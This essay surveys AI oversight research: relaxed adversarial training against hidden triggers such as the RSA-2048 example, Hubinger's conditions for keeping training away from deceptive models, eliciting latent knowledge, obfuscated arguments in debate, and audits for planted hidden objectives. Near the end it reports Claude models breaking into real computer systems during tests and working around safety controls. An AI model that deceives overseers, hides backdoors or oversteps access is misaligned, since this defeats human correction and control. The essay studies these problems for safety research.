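Recognising a bad output can be easier than defining badness because whoever writes the definition has to think of every case beforehand. The rule against listed chemical weapons fails when a proposal describes two ordinary plants whose products are lethal if mixed. An overseer reviewing that proposal doesn't need to have foreseen it. They can notice that the plants share a drain, ask the assistant what happens when the two products mix, and check who ordered the plants and where they will be built. An overseer can also use concepts they could not put into a program. AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022),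 a podcast episode, describes the work of Ziegler's group as an attempt to train language models on their failures when no computer program can define a failure.

Ziegler and colleagues set up the problem by assuming an oversight process that could safely detect a catastrophe in any new example. They imagined paying people to examine a few tens of thousands of outputs closely during training, while the finished model might produce hundreds of millions. They did not expect existing techniques to prevent every failure, and very low failure rates are hard to measure, so they proposed instead to measure the failure rate on inputs that an adversary designed to cause failures, and how hard it is to find a new input that causes one.

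Recognising a failure helps only if someone finds it first. Shah doubted that testers could ever know they had found every way for an agent to fail, when missing one is enough for a catastrophe. Christiano had made a similar point with a simple model in which finding the *N*th failure takes 2^*N* seconds. Testers would then need about thirteen months to find the 25th failure. If the search outside testing is a million times faster, it could reach the 45th in the same time. More testing helps very little in this model, so Christiano looked for ways to make the adversary's job easier.

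Shah expected that proving a model has no failures, as opposed to searching for them, would take far more resources with a judge in place of a formula. Christiano replied that the extra resources might be modest if the safety property is easy to satisfy and the task takes up most of the model's capacity. He also suggested that developers might not need a specification. They could let the adversary propose attacks from a wider range than real inputs cover, and have an outside judge of catastrophes evaluate them.

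Current plans still combine a judge with an adversary. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), amplified oversight provides the right incentives on individual inputs, and adversarial training extends the good behaviour to inputs that might never come up in ordinary training.

### A trigger that no tester can produce

No adversary can write certain inputs, however well it understands the model. Christiano's example, which he calls silly, uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. It is the product of two primes that nobody has published. Suppose the engineering assistant behaves perfectly until its input contains those primes, and then designs something lethal. The assistant can quickly check a proposed pair by multiplying them. The adversary may know exactly what triggers the lethal design and still be unable to write the input,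 because it would have to factor the number. If someone publishes the factors years later, the assistant may well come across them.

Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* generalises the example to any condition that is easier to check than to produce. A deceptive model could wait for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and the adversary couldn't show that such an input exists. A more ordinary model might wait for the year 2030, because the date is a good clue to whether training is over. Judging outputs is attractive because recognising something is easier than producing it, but here that works against the adversary, which has to construct a cue that the model only has to recognise.

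Some readers suggested letting the adversary edit the model. If a circuit inside the assistant amounts to "when the factors appear, do harm", a small edit might turn it into "do harm", which any tester would notice. Others replied that a model could contain the same rule in such a tangled form that no small edit would expose it. The method might also wrongly reject a good model, such as one with a circuit for predicting what a hostile opponent will do.

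Christiano's solution, relaxed adversarial training, lets the adversary describe the input instead of writing it. He calls such a description a pseudo-input, such as "a project file that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The overseer then considers what the model would do in a situation that fits the description.

A good agent must be able to behave acceptably on all pseudo-inputs without great difficulty, and if a bad agent fails on any, the adversary must be able to easily find one that it fails on. The first requirement rules out descriptions such as "inputs that would make the assistant want to kill everyone", which no agent can pass because the description includes the failure.

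### What the overseer estimates

In the formulas, Amp(*M*) stands for the amplified overseer. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) defines it as the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to the model *M*. In practice, the model can sometimes take the human's place.

In the simplest version of relaxed adversarial training, the developers put two questions to Amp(*M*). They ask for a pseudo-input on which *M* is particularly likely to recommend something unacceptable, and call the answer Adv(*M*). They then ask whether *M* is unacceptable on that pseudo-input. *C* is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no, and the model's penalty in training is

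*L* = *C*(*M*, Adv(*M*)).

Hubinger saw two drawbacks. Somebody has to decide which descriptions the adversary may use, and the penalty is the same for a bizarre situation as for one that will arise every week. He therefore replaced the yes-or-no answer with a probability. Let *x* be an input that the model meets in deployment, let α(*x*) mean that *x* fits the description α, and let *C*(*M*, *x*) now mean that *M* behaves unacceptably on *x*. Then

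*P*(*C*(*M*, *x*)) ≈ max over α of *P*(α(*x*)) · *P*(*C*(*M*, *x*) | α(*x*)).

The right-hand side takes the chance that a described situation arises, multiplies it by the chance that the model misbehaves if it does, and uses the description for which the product is largest. Nobody has statistics for such things, so the overseer estimates both. With *P*_M for Amp(*M*)'s estimates and α for the adversary's choice, Adv(*M*), the penalty becomes

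*L* = *P*_M(α(*x*)) · *P*_M(*C*(*M*, *x*) | α(*x*)).

Probabilities of logical statements are not always well defined, so Hubinger proposes asking the overseer for a price instead. For the probability of A given B, the overseer names the break-even price of a contract that pays $1 if both statements are true and refunds the full price if B is false.

Suppose the overseer of the engineering assistant is considering two descriptions. It expects one project file in 10,000 to contain the factors of RSA-2048 and thinks the assistant would misbehave on 90% of those files, which gives a product of 0.00009. It expects 2% of projects to involve pesticides and thinks the assistant would misbehave on one in 1,000 of those, which gives 0.00002. The adversary does best with the RSA description because it has the larger product, so the penalty is 0.00009.

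If the two descriptions never overlap and together cover every failure, the assistant's true failure rate is 0.00011 per project, and the chance of at least one failure over 10,000 projects is about 67%. Even with perfect estimates, the penalty is lower than the true rate because it counts only the failures that fit a single description. A model with a thousand unrelated faults could therefore receive a small penalty until the adversary found a description broad enough to include most of them. In this example, the description "pesticides or the factors of RSA-2048" would close the gap. Hubinger believed that the approximation was exact only if some description matched the unacceptable inputs precisely, but a reader pointed out that a description only needs to cover all of them.

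An adversary could always answer "any input on which *M* is unacceptable". That answer covers every failure, so the overseer would have to estimate the chance of misbehaviour without any help from the adversary. Hubinger considered asking for that estimate directly, without an adversary, but saw two reasons to keep one. Developers can require the adversary to describe situations in a form that the overseer finds easy to check. They can also train it separately, by rewarding it for finding descriptions that raise the estimated chance of misbehaviour.

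For the scheme to work, the overseer must be right when it gives a low probability of failure. If a model is bad, there must be a description that convinces the overseer that it is bad, and the adversary must be able to find that description. Training must also be able to find a good model that the overseer can be confident about. Hubinger thought this last requirement was the most critical, because an overseer should be uncertain about any model it doesn't understand.

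In the RSA example, suppose the overseer can't see inside the assistant and puts the chance of misbehaviour on those files at 10%. The penalty is then 0.00001, even if the assistant would never misbehave. To lower it to 0.000001, the overseer would have to become 99% sure that the factors have no bad effect, without any test files to try. Hubinger hopes that a condition matters only if the model can test for it, and that an overseer with the model's help should know about every such condition. That would take very good tools for looking inside the model. The copies of the model that help the overseer must also be trustworthy. Hubinger treats this as a separate difficulty and calls it the recursion problem.

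Hubinger also describes using the overseer's estimate for occasional inspections instead of as a penalty. But he doubted that inspecting a finished model would reveal that it was actively deceptive. He thought the checks probably had to be part of training, to prevent a deceptive model from developing.

### Six conditions on what the overseer checks

To keep training away from deceptive models, the overseer needs something to check before deception appears. Hubinger worked out what this should be in notes from around 2020. He considered whether a model is in fact non-catastrophic (*S*), whether it meets the acceptability predicate (*A*), and whether the overseer thinks it does (*O*). His two most basic conditions exclude three of the eight possible combinations, and he names the remaining five.

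| Non-catastrophic (*S*) | Meets the predicate (*A*) | Overseer approves (*O*) | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Effective |
| Yes | Yes | No | Overseer-disallowed |
| Yes | No | No | Acceptability-disallowed |
| No | No | No | Detectably catastrophic |
| No | No | Yes | Undetectably catastrophic |

The two "disallowed" groups are harmless models that the overseer rejects, and Hubinger calls them the buffer zone. The catastrophic models, detectable or not, are the danger zone. His six conditions are these:

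1. **Basic acceptability.** Every model that meets the predicate is non-catastrophic (*A* implies *S*).
2. **Basic oversight.** If a non-catastrophic model has the overseer's approval, it does meet the predicate (*S* and *O* together imply *A*).
3. **Buffer.** No single step of training takes a model from the effective group into the danger zone.
4. **Oversight gradient.** Inside the buffer zone, every step of training takes the model further from the danger zone.
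5. **Performance competitiveness.** The best effective model is not much worse than the best non-catastrophic model.
6. **Training competitiveness.** Adding the overseer's check does not make training much harder.

Suppose the predicate for the engineering assistant is that it considers only its current project. During training, the assistant starts to leave notes for the next engineer. It is still harmless, but it no longer meets the predicate. The overseer objects, and the next steps of training remove the habit. If the buffer and gradient conditions hold, training corrects the assistant this way every time it drifts, and an assistant that began harmless stays harmless. The overseer never faces a deceptive assistant, so it doesn't need to be able to recognise one.

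Hubinger included detectably catastrophic models in the danger zone because he didn't trust training to repair them. Another training step might only teach the model to hide the problem.

The buffer condition calls for a wide buffer zone, while the performance condition calls for a narrow one. For example, an assistant that ignores later projects won't choose standard parts that would make the next plant cheaper to build. The buffer can also disappear as models improve. Early in training, a model that begins to deceive does it badly, and the overseer notices. A more capable model might deceive skilfully from the first attempt, so a single training step could take it from effective to undetectably catastrophic. If the overseer checks the model only once every hundred steps, the buffer has to be at least a hundred steps wide.

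Training must also start outside the danger zone. Hubinger leaves this requirement off his list of six conditions because it doesn't depend on the predicate. He thought a randomly initialised network was fairly likely to be safe in this sense, at least if deception is the main worry. But he warned that the requirement could fail when developers first train a language model and then try to make it safe. Companies now build most chatbots in that order, so this assumption deserves as much scrutiny as the six conditions.

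### When the verdict is the definition

If *A* is set equal to *O*, so that a model is acceptable exactly when the overseer approves it, any overseer meets the basic oversight condition, even one that approves models at random. Basic acceptability then requires that no undetectably catastrophic models exist, and Hubinger thought developers were unlikely to build an overseer that good. Under his own conditions, any number of these models can exist as long as training never reaches one.

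Someone who wants to keep *A* equal to *O* could borrow this idea and require the overseer to be right only about models that training can reach. But the buffer condition still applies, so the overseer must reject some harmless models on every route to the danger zone. An overseer that only judged whether a model is catastrophic, and did so perfectly, would first object when the model was already catastrophic. To create a buffer, it has to apply a stricter standard than the absence of catastrophe. That standard is itself a property, and the overseer can be mistaken about whether a model has it.

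Hubinger therefore wants the overseer to check a simpler property that rules out deception. His leading candidate was myopia, though he left the research agenda unfinished. The overview of 11 proposals describes a myopic model as one that chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would answer, rather than by the output's consequences.

He gives several reasons against looking for deception itself. A model that isn't deceptive today may become so once it has more information or more time to think, and a deceptive model will try to defeat the inspection. Methods that catch clumsy deception may stop working when models get better at deceiving. He also cites Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. This reason is weaker than the others because the theorem applies equally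 to myopic behaviour. It favours checking for myopia, the simpler property, only if the overseer can check how the model works inside or can reject any model it is unsure about.

Not everyone accepts the advice to avoid looking for deception directly. The researcher who described ARC's plans hopes for technology that would describe the algorithms inside a model as it trains and flag deceptive alignment, so that developers could train against whatever is flagged. In Hubinger's terms, that means trusting training inside the danger zone. This approach could be reasonable if ARC's methods work on a model trying to defeat them, but those methods don't exist yet.

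In Hubinger's version of the proposal, the developers fix part of the definition in advance with a one-sentence rule that the engineering assistant must consider only its current project. They have no formula for what counts as trying to influence later projects, so the overseer examines the assistant and decides whether it is doing that. This question is narrower than whether a transcript is catastrophic, which Christiano's oracle has to decide, and it should be easier to answer.

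The narrower question leaves out some dangers, such as a project that itself requires a doomsday device. Hubinger accepts this because his *S* is deliberately weak, and may require only that the model isn't deceptive. The assistant has to learn to refuse the doomsday project through ordinary training for good behaviour, which provides only an average-case guarantee.

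## What an amplified overseer can find out about a model

To decide whether the engineering assistant is trying to influence later projects, the overseer has to know why it chose one design over another. The design may not reveal this, because the drawings would look the same whether the assistant picked standard valves because they are cheap or because they will limit what the next engineers can build.

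The overseer therefore needs what Christiano calls informed oversight to uncover hidden motives and hazards like the by-products the analyst had never heard of.

### Knowing at least as much as the model

Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* tries to define exactly how much the overseer must know. A question-answering system has ascription universality if the system is better informed than any particular simpler computation. "Ascription" means attributing beliefs to a computation, even if nothing in it is labelled as a belief.

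In simplified form, let *X* be some quantity, *a* the overseer's estimate of it, and *c* the estimate that the model's computation seems to contain. The overseer "epistemically dominates" the model if people who know *a* would not change their minds on learning *c*:

*E*[*X* | *a*, *c*] = *a*.

Suppose the overseer puts the chance that a seal in the plant will fail at 2%, and engineers later discover that the assistant's calculations imply 30%. If the discovery would make the engineers raise their estimate above 2%, the overseer didn't dominate the assistant. But if the overseer had already seen the 30% and discounted it because the assistant had assumed the wrong grade of steel, the engineers could stay at 2%. The overseer can disagree with the assistant and still dominate it, provided it has taken the assistant's information into account.

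An overseer like this would make training much safer. If the assistant always picks the design the overseer rates highest, and people trust the overseer's ratings more than the assistant's beliefs or their own, they should agree with every choice the assistant makes. The design might still fail for a reason neither the assistant nor the overseer knew about, but that would be an honest mistake.

Nobody knows whether amplification can produce such an overseer. Christiano asks whether large enough teams of humans can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works but is fundamentally beyond human understanding. For example, a network trained on millions of laboratory results might predict corrosion from patterns that no chemist could describe. A team could check the network's past predictions, but not its reasons for a new one. Christiano believes that HCH, the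 endless tree of Hugh's copies, must be universal in this sense for his training scheme to work.

According to *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, the overseer doesn't need full universality, because the overseer only has to know more than the model on questions that matter for safety. But most of those questions are about the model's own internal structure, where knowing more than the model is hardest. The overseer might only need to understand enough to rule out malign behaviour, but the formal definition doesn't yet express that weaker requirement.

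### Who has to prove what

An overseer who knows less than the model can still avoid approving a bad model by refusing to approve anything it doesn't understand. Hubinger's scheme depends on this default. The overseer can reject a bad model without proving that it is bad, as long as it remains unconvinced that the model is good. The adversary can help by describing a moderately plausible way for things to go wrong. If the model is opaque, this can be any failure that its visible parts don't rule out.

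To be accepted, a good assistant must be transparent enough that the overseer can be confident of noticing any unacceptable behaviour. An overseer with poor tools might have to reject every assistant, even if all of them were harmless, which would leave the developers with nothing to use. Rejecting models by default protects people from a deceptive model only if the developers are willing to accept that result.

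Hubinger concludes that his approach has little chance of working without much better ways to see inside models. The overseer would need to know which facts a model relies on without stating them, which of those facts most affect its decisions, and how the model would behave in situations that nobody can construct. If the model searches among possible plans, the overseer would also need to know what the model is searching for.

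Developers might get this information by inspecting a trained model, by rewarding transparency during training, or by designing the model to be easier to understand. Hubinger considers building a model with a separate component for its objective. The overseer could then check that component closely, and check only that the others don't favour one set of values over another. He also considers having a human make decisions by consulting a model that predicts the world and has no objective. It isn't clear that either design could compete with ordinary models.

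### When an honest answer and an expected answer look the same

Instead of examining the model's internals, the overseer could train the model to report what it knows. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 ARC report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, explains why this is difficult. In its main example, an AI protects a diamond in a vault, and a predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show. A thief could steal the diamond and place a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor might represent the theft internally while correctly forecasting that the video will look normal.

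The developers therefore train a reporter, a network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where they know the answer. A reporter could get all of these cases right either by translating the information in the predictor's internal state or by working out what a person watching the video would believe. The two methods give different answers only when the person is wrong, so a reporter that copies human beliefs will answer that the diamond is still there when a screen in front of the camera fools the person.

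A more capable overseer doesn't remove this counterexample. If the developers use an AI-assisted team that can spot any screen, the reporter may learn to give the answer that the team would believe. It will then fail the first time a theft fools the team. An engineering assistant trained this way could answer correctly about every seal that engineers have tested but repeat their mistake about the one they have misunderstood.

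ARC wanted a method that works in the worst case, so it treated one plausible failure as enough to reject a proposal. The counterexample shows that developers can't tell from perfect answers in training whether a network has learned to copy human beliefs, though it doesn't show that real networks will learn to do this.

### An argument whose flaw nobody can find

In a debate, the overseer doesn't have to rely on one model's honesty, because an opponent has an incentive to expose false claims. Beth Barnes and Christiano described a serious problem with this in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). A dishonest debater can divide a false claim into many parts so that both debaters know there is a mistake somewhere but neither can find it.

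In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), a dishonest debater claims that a number *x* is prime. Like RSA-2048, *x* is too hard to factor, but a standard test quickly shows that it is not prime without revealing its factors. The debater divides the numbers between 1 and *x* into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. The opponent knows that this is false but has to choose one range to dispute, which the debater then divides into ten more. The opponent would have to factor *x* to show where the mistake is.

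If a human judge rejected any long argument that the opponent called false, even if the opponent couldn't say where it went wrong, a dishonest opponent could defeat a correct argument by calling it false. In 2024, Brown-Cohen and other researchers avoided this problem by requiring the debater to write out the complete argument in a form that a human could judge. For a large program, the debater would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works, and the debate would lose its main advantage, which is that the human reads only the disputed part.

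### What prover-estimator debate guarantees

The newer protocol gives the debaters different jobs. The prover divides a question into smaller claims, and the estimator assigns a probability to each. The prover then picks a claim whose probability seems wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and divides that claim into smaller ones. If the prover is right about the direction of the error, it gains points in proportion to the error's size. If it is wrong, it loses points. At the end, a human judges a claim simple enough to settle directly.

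Suppose exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor of *x*, and neither debater knows which. The estimator can say that one of the ten claims is false, with a 10% chance for each, which is consistent with the estimator's view that *x* is not prime. The prover will probably pick a range that has no factor, but the estimator was wrong about that range by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the factor again among ten smaller ranges, the next error is about one point, so she gains very little from the obfuscation.

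An honest prover needs protection too. If *x* really is prime, the estimator could give the same answers, and each would again be off by only 10 percentage points although the conclusion was completely wrong. The protocol therefore multiplies the stakes in each new round by a number ρ, which depends on how sensitive the argument is to small errors. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Where ten claims must all be true, ρ is 10, so the estimator loses as much for an error of 10 percentage points in the next round as for a complete error in this one.

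Some arguments are less sensitive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of asking whether most studies of a drug find that it works, when two thirds do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the answer, so ρ is 4.

The main theorem makes two promises. Let *d* be the number of times the debate divides a claim. An honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average against any estimator, however powerful, if she can answer all the smaller claims and her argument is stable, meaning that its sensitivity stays within the chosen ρ. The other promise limits a dishonest prover. Some estimator with only moderately more computing power can hold any prover to

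*P*(correct) / ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where *P*(correct) is how often her original answer is right and η is a small allowance for the estimator's mistakes. This limit holds even for unstable or obfuscated arguments. The protocol will therefore reject some true claims that nobody can support with a stable argument, which is a cautious default much like Hubinger's.

If training reaches an equilibrium of this game, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is now a target that the developers choose. For a target of 95% correct answers with ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, the theorem requires that the prover's ability to answer the smaller claims and the stability of its argument each fail on at most one question in 25,600. The proof's bound on the estimator's size also includes a factor of 1/η², which is about 655 million here. Training might succeed with far less, but the theorem doesn't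 guarantee it.

The proof also assumes that the human's final judgments are correct, and its guarantee holds on average over a known range of questions. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, caused by that preprint's definition of stability.

### How much help improves a judge

Experiments on debate usually use questions with known answers and give the judge less information or ability than the debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had people and language models judge answers to questions about stories they couldn't read. Two stronger models that could read the story argued for opposite answers and supplied quotations the judge could trust. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% with no help to 88%, and language model judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%.

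Much of this gain could come from learning what was in the story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) also included tasks such as mathematics and programming, in which the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate produced more accurate judgments than consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong. Debate also improved on a judge working alone when the judge couldn't read the source text, but the results were mixed when the judge and debaters had the same information. An overseer of the engineering assistant would often be in the second position, with all the drawings but not enough skill to see what they imply.

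The models in those experiments are now old. In a more recent study, Rahman and colleagues (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19, on which many already had strong opinions. Their judgments were about 10% more accurate when two AI advisers debated than when a single AI gave advice. The human judges were right about 70% of the time, while AI judges given human-like backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time. If AI judges are more accurate than the people they assist, developers will be tempted to leave people out of the judging.

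The form of the help also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity: A Goal for Amplified Oversight* (2025), Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to check facts in AI output. An AI assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too heavily when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. For a chemical plant, this suggests showing the overseer a seal's test results before any AI's opinion of it.

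These experiments show that AI help can improve human judgment, and by a large margin when the AI can point to evidence the person hasn't seen. But the researchers could measure the improvement only because they already knew the answers. They didn't test whether judges can detect a model that is hiding its aims, which requires a different kind of experiment.

### Looking for an objective that someone planted

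In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a secret aim and asked others to find the aim. The model had learned to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong.

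Four teams investigated the model without knowing what its aim was. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the aim. The fourth team could only talk to the model and didn't find it. The training data included documents that described the flaws, which gave the successful teams an advantage they might not have with a real hidden aim.

AI systems can now do some of this work. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave the same model to an AI investigator, which found the hidden aim in 13% of its attempts. When another AI combined the findings of many investigators, the success rate rose to 42%.

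We can use that rate to estimate roughly how much a clean audit lowers the chance that a new model has a hidden aim. Suppose that chance is 10% before the audit, and the audit finds a hidden aim 42% of the time when there is one and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 6%.

*AuditBench* (2026) tested AI investigators on 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, including secret political loyalties. Tools that worked well by themselves often failed to help the investigators. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and trained the model not to confess. The detection rate for one set of planted behaviours may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate for another set, and even less reliable for aims that nobody planted.

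A model may also recognise that it is in a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) ran simulations in which a model works as a research assistant at an AI company. They looked for attempts to sabotage safety research and measured whether the model could distinguish the simulation from real use. Without that measurement, an overseer can't judge how well good behaviour in the simulation predicts good behaviour in real use.

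### How Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5.5

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, it had to judge a model that had no planted aim, without a known answer to check its judgment against. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a report on its testing, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Anthropic presents this assessment as unchanged and refers to its August risk report for the reasons.

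Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument into eight main claims. Some concern the models, such as the claim that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others concern safeguards that should limit the damage if a model is misaligned. The claim closest to Hubinger's question is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment throughout their behaviour that Anthropic hasn't discovered.

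Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. These reasons are not fully independent, because experience with earlier models is reassuring only if the assessments of those models were good enough to detect misalignment. Hubinger's overseer starts out uncertain about each model and waits for proof, while Anthropic starts with a favourable view based partly on previous models. The report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that some misalignment may appear only in situations that are hard to find.

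The most comprehensive alignment test was an automated behavioural audit. It had roughly 2,000 scenarios, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far and was much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic had also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents.

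Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a broader set of evidence. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 in internal use, reviewed its training data, analysed its internals and tested its ability to evade safeguards. The model worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, apparently to finish users' tasks. It was also among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing secret side tasks undetected, which Anthropic took as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. Claude also reviewed the alignment assessment, so the reviewer may share errors with the model being assessed.

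Audit scores don't seem to have determined the risk rating. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on the behavioural audit than Claude Opus 5, and Opus 5.5 did better than both, but Anthropic rated the risk as low for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 had relied on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic considered "very low". Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" after it discovered that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic itself judged how far those incidents should change the rating.

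Outsiders checked only parts of this process. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release. It studied whether the model would greatly speed up AI research, and says its summary doesn't assess the model's alignment. Anthropic could edit that summary before METR approved the final text. Anthropic also names Frontier Design as an outside evaluator.

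A separate review of the argument in the August report appeared on October 20, four weeks after the release. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the reviewers state that it made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. Such a review can find weak reasoning but not behaviour that Anthropic overlooked or left out.

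Outsiders played a larger part in the alignment assessment of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's February *System Card* (2026) for that model includes alignment testing by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI systems. METR (2026) also reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the model's risk of committing sabotage. None of them could have considered a January incident in which an early version of the model gained access to a real system, because Anthropic didn't discover it until August.

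Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic came across that set while gathering material to share with METR.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The new search found all four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. That is some evidence that the search works, but four cases are too few to measure how much it misses. A search that missed 30% of incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time, assuming each detection was independent.

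## Whether every overseer needs another overseer

Every amplified overseer is limited by the AI it relies on. When Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million flagged transcripts, for example, the review could be no better than Claude. If the engineering assistant's overseer asks an AI how two chemicals react, and the AI lies or gets it wrong, even a careful, well-meaning human may approve a deadly chemical plant. So the overseer's AI help has to be acceptable too, and someone has to judge whether it is.

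Requiring every overseer to have another overseer could start an endless chain. A second overseer would check the first one's AI tools, a third would check the second one's tools, and nobody could rely on any verdict until a final judge had approved all the others. The chain can stop only at a judge whom people trust for some other reason, usually a human. The endless tree of copies in HCH needs no final judge, but only because nobody has to build it.

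Ending the chain with a human doesn't help if the human's information comes from the model under inspection, because the judgment then depends on the model it is meant to check. Suppose the developers think there is a 10% chance that the model is deceptive, and they ask copies of it whether it is safe. The copies will answer yes whether the model is honest or deceptive. If the developers have no other evidence, the chance of deception is still 10% after the inspection.

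The developers could instead build a finite chain. A trusted human checks a weak AI, the two of them check a slightly stronger one, and so on up to the engineering assistant. This avoids both the endless chain and the circle, but errors add up. If each of 20 steps has an independent 1% chance of letting a bad model through, the chance that at least one step fails is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. To keep the total at 1%, each step could fail only about once in 2,000 times.

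### Oversight along the path that training takes

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* separates two problems. The recursion problem is how to keep the amplified overseer from behaving unacceptably when the model inside it already does. The oversight problem is how an overseer that is assumed to be acceptable could correct an unacceptable model. An overseer needs both honesty and enough knowledge to correct the model, and it can have one without the other.

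Hubinger would keep humans involved, at least at first, so that the amplified overseer is more capable and better aligned than the model alone. As with his six conditions, the overseer doesn't have to resist corruption by a deceptive model, as long as training never produces one.

Developers can build the overseer from an older version of the model that they already trust. Suppose a model that starts to go wrong needs at least 1,000 training steps before it can fool an overseer built from an earlier version. Every 1,000 steps, the developers have the old version search the copies saved since that version. It checks the middle copy first. If that copy is acceptable, the fault must have appeared later, so it next checks the middle of the second half. About ten such checks are enough to find the step where the fault appeared. The developers then go back to just before that step and retrain in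 a way that avoids the fault.

The 1,000 steps are counted up to the point where the model can *deceive* its overseer, which may be long after it first becomes unacceptable. An assistant that goes wrong at step 300 will still be caught at step 1,000 if it is a poor liar until then. But nobody knows in advance how long the interval is, and it may shrink as models become more capable. The search also assumes that a fault persists once it appears. If a fault comes and goes, the old version could search the wrong half of the record.

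This method is still a chain, because trust in each version depends on trust in the one before it. A training run of 100,000 steps would need 100 handovers. If each handover had a 1% risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%.

Hubinger also considers breaking the circle by making the adversary a separate system. Somebody would then have to vouch for the adversary, but that could be much easier than vouching for the engineering assistant, because the adversary could have a very narrow job, such as proving theorems about the model, and training data too limited for it to learn complex deception. A chain of judges does no harm if each judge is easier to check than the thing it judges, since the chain soon reaches one that people can check themselves.

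### Building up from a trusted first step

Christiano's plan, iterated amplification, uses the chain of overseers as a training method. A person works with many copies of a small trusted model, and the developers train a new model to do quickly what this group does slowly, a step called distillation. The new model then replaces the old one, and the process repeats. In each round, the new model should be more capable than one old copy but less capable than the whole group, so the group should be able to check it.

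In 2018 Christiano suggested combining this with formal verification, using a learned model of the overseer as the specification. This model can be very slow because it isn't needed once the finished system is running. Verification would then show that a fast model satisfies the specification given by the slow, reliable one.

Developers still need a reason to trust the model of the overseer, and Christiano proposes establishing that trust in stages. If they have a trusted model of one unaided person, they can combine copies of it to get a trusted model of an amplified person. They use this model as the specification for the next system, amplify again, and continue. For the engineering assistant, the first stage might be a model that only checks whether a certain compound appears in a list. Later stages would combine thousands of such answers into a judgment about a whole plant.

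Everything then depends on the first model, and Christiano saw several ways to make it safer. Developers might limit it to a small range of questions, or use a weak model because guarantees are easier to get for one. They might even replace the person with some simple, explicit core of reasoning.

If the proofs are sound, this chain doesn't pick up new random errors as the 20-step chain does, but it can still pass on old ones. If the model of the first person includes a false belief about which reactions are dangerous, every later stage may provably preserve that belief.

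### Voting against accumulated errors

Without proofs, combining models makes the result less reliable. Suppose a person uses ten AI helpers, each with a 1% chance of being malicious, and one malicious helper is enough to spoil the result. The group then fails about 10% of the time. If the developers distil that group into a new helper and combine ten of those, the failure rate rises to about 63%.

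In 2016 Christiano proposed reliability amplification to bring the failure rate back down. The developers draw three agents at random from the process that produces them. The agents talk, each proposes an action, and each votes for every proposal it approves of. The system then chooses at random among the proposals with the most votes.

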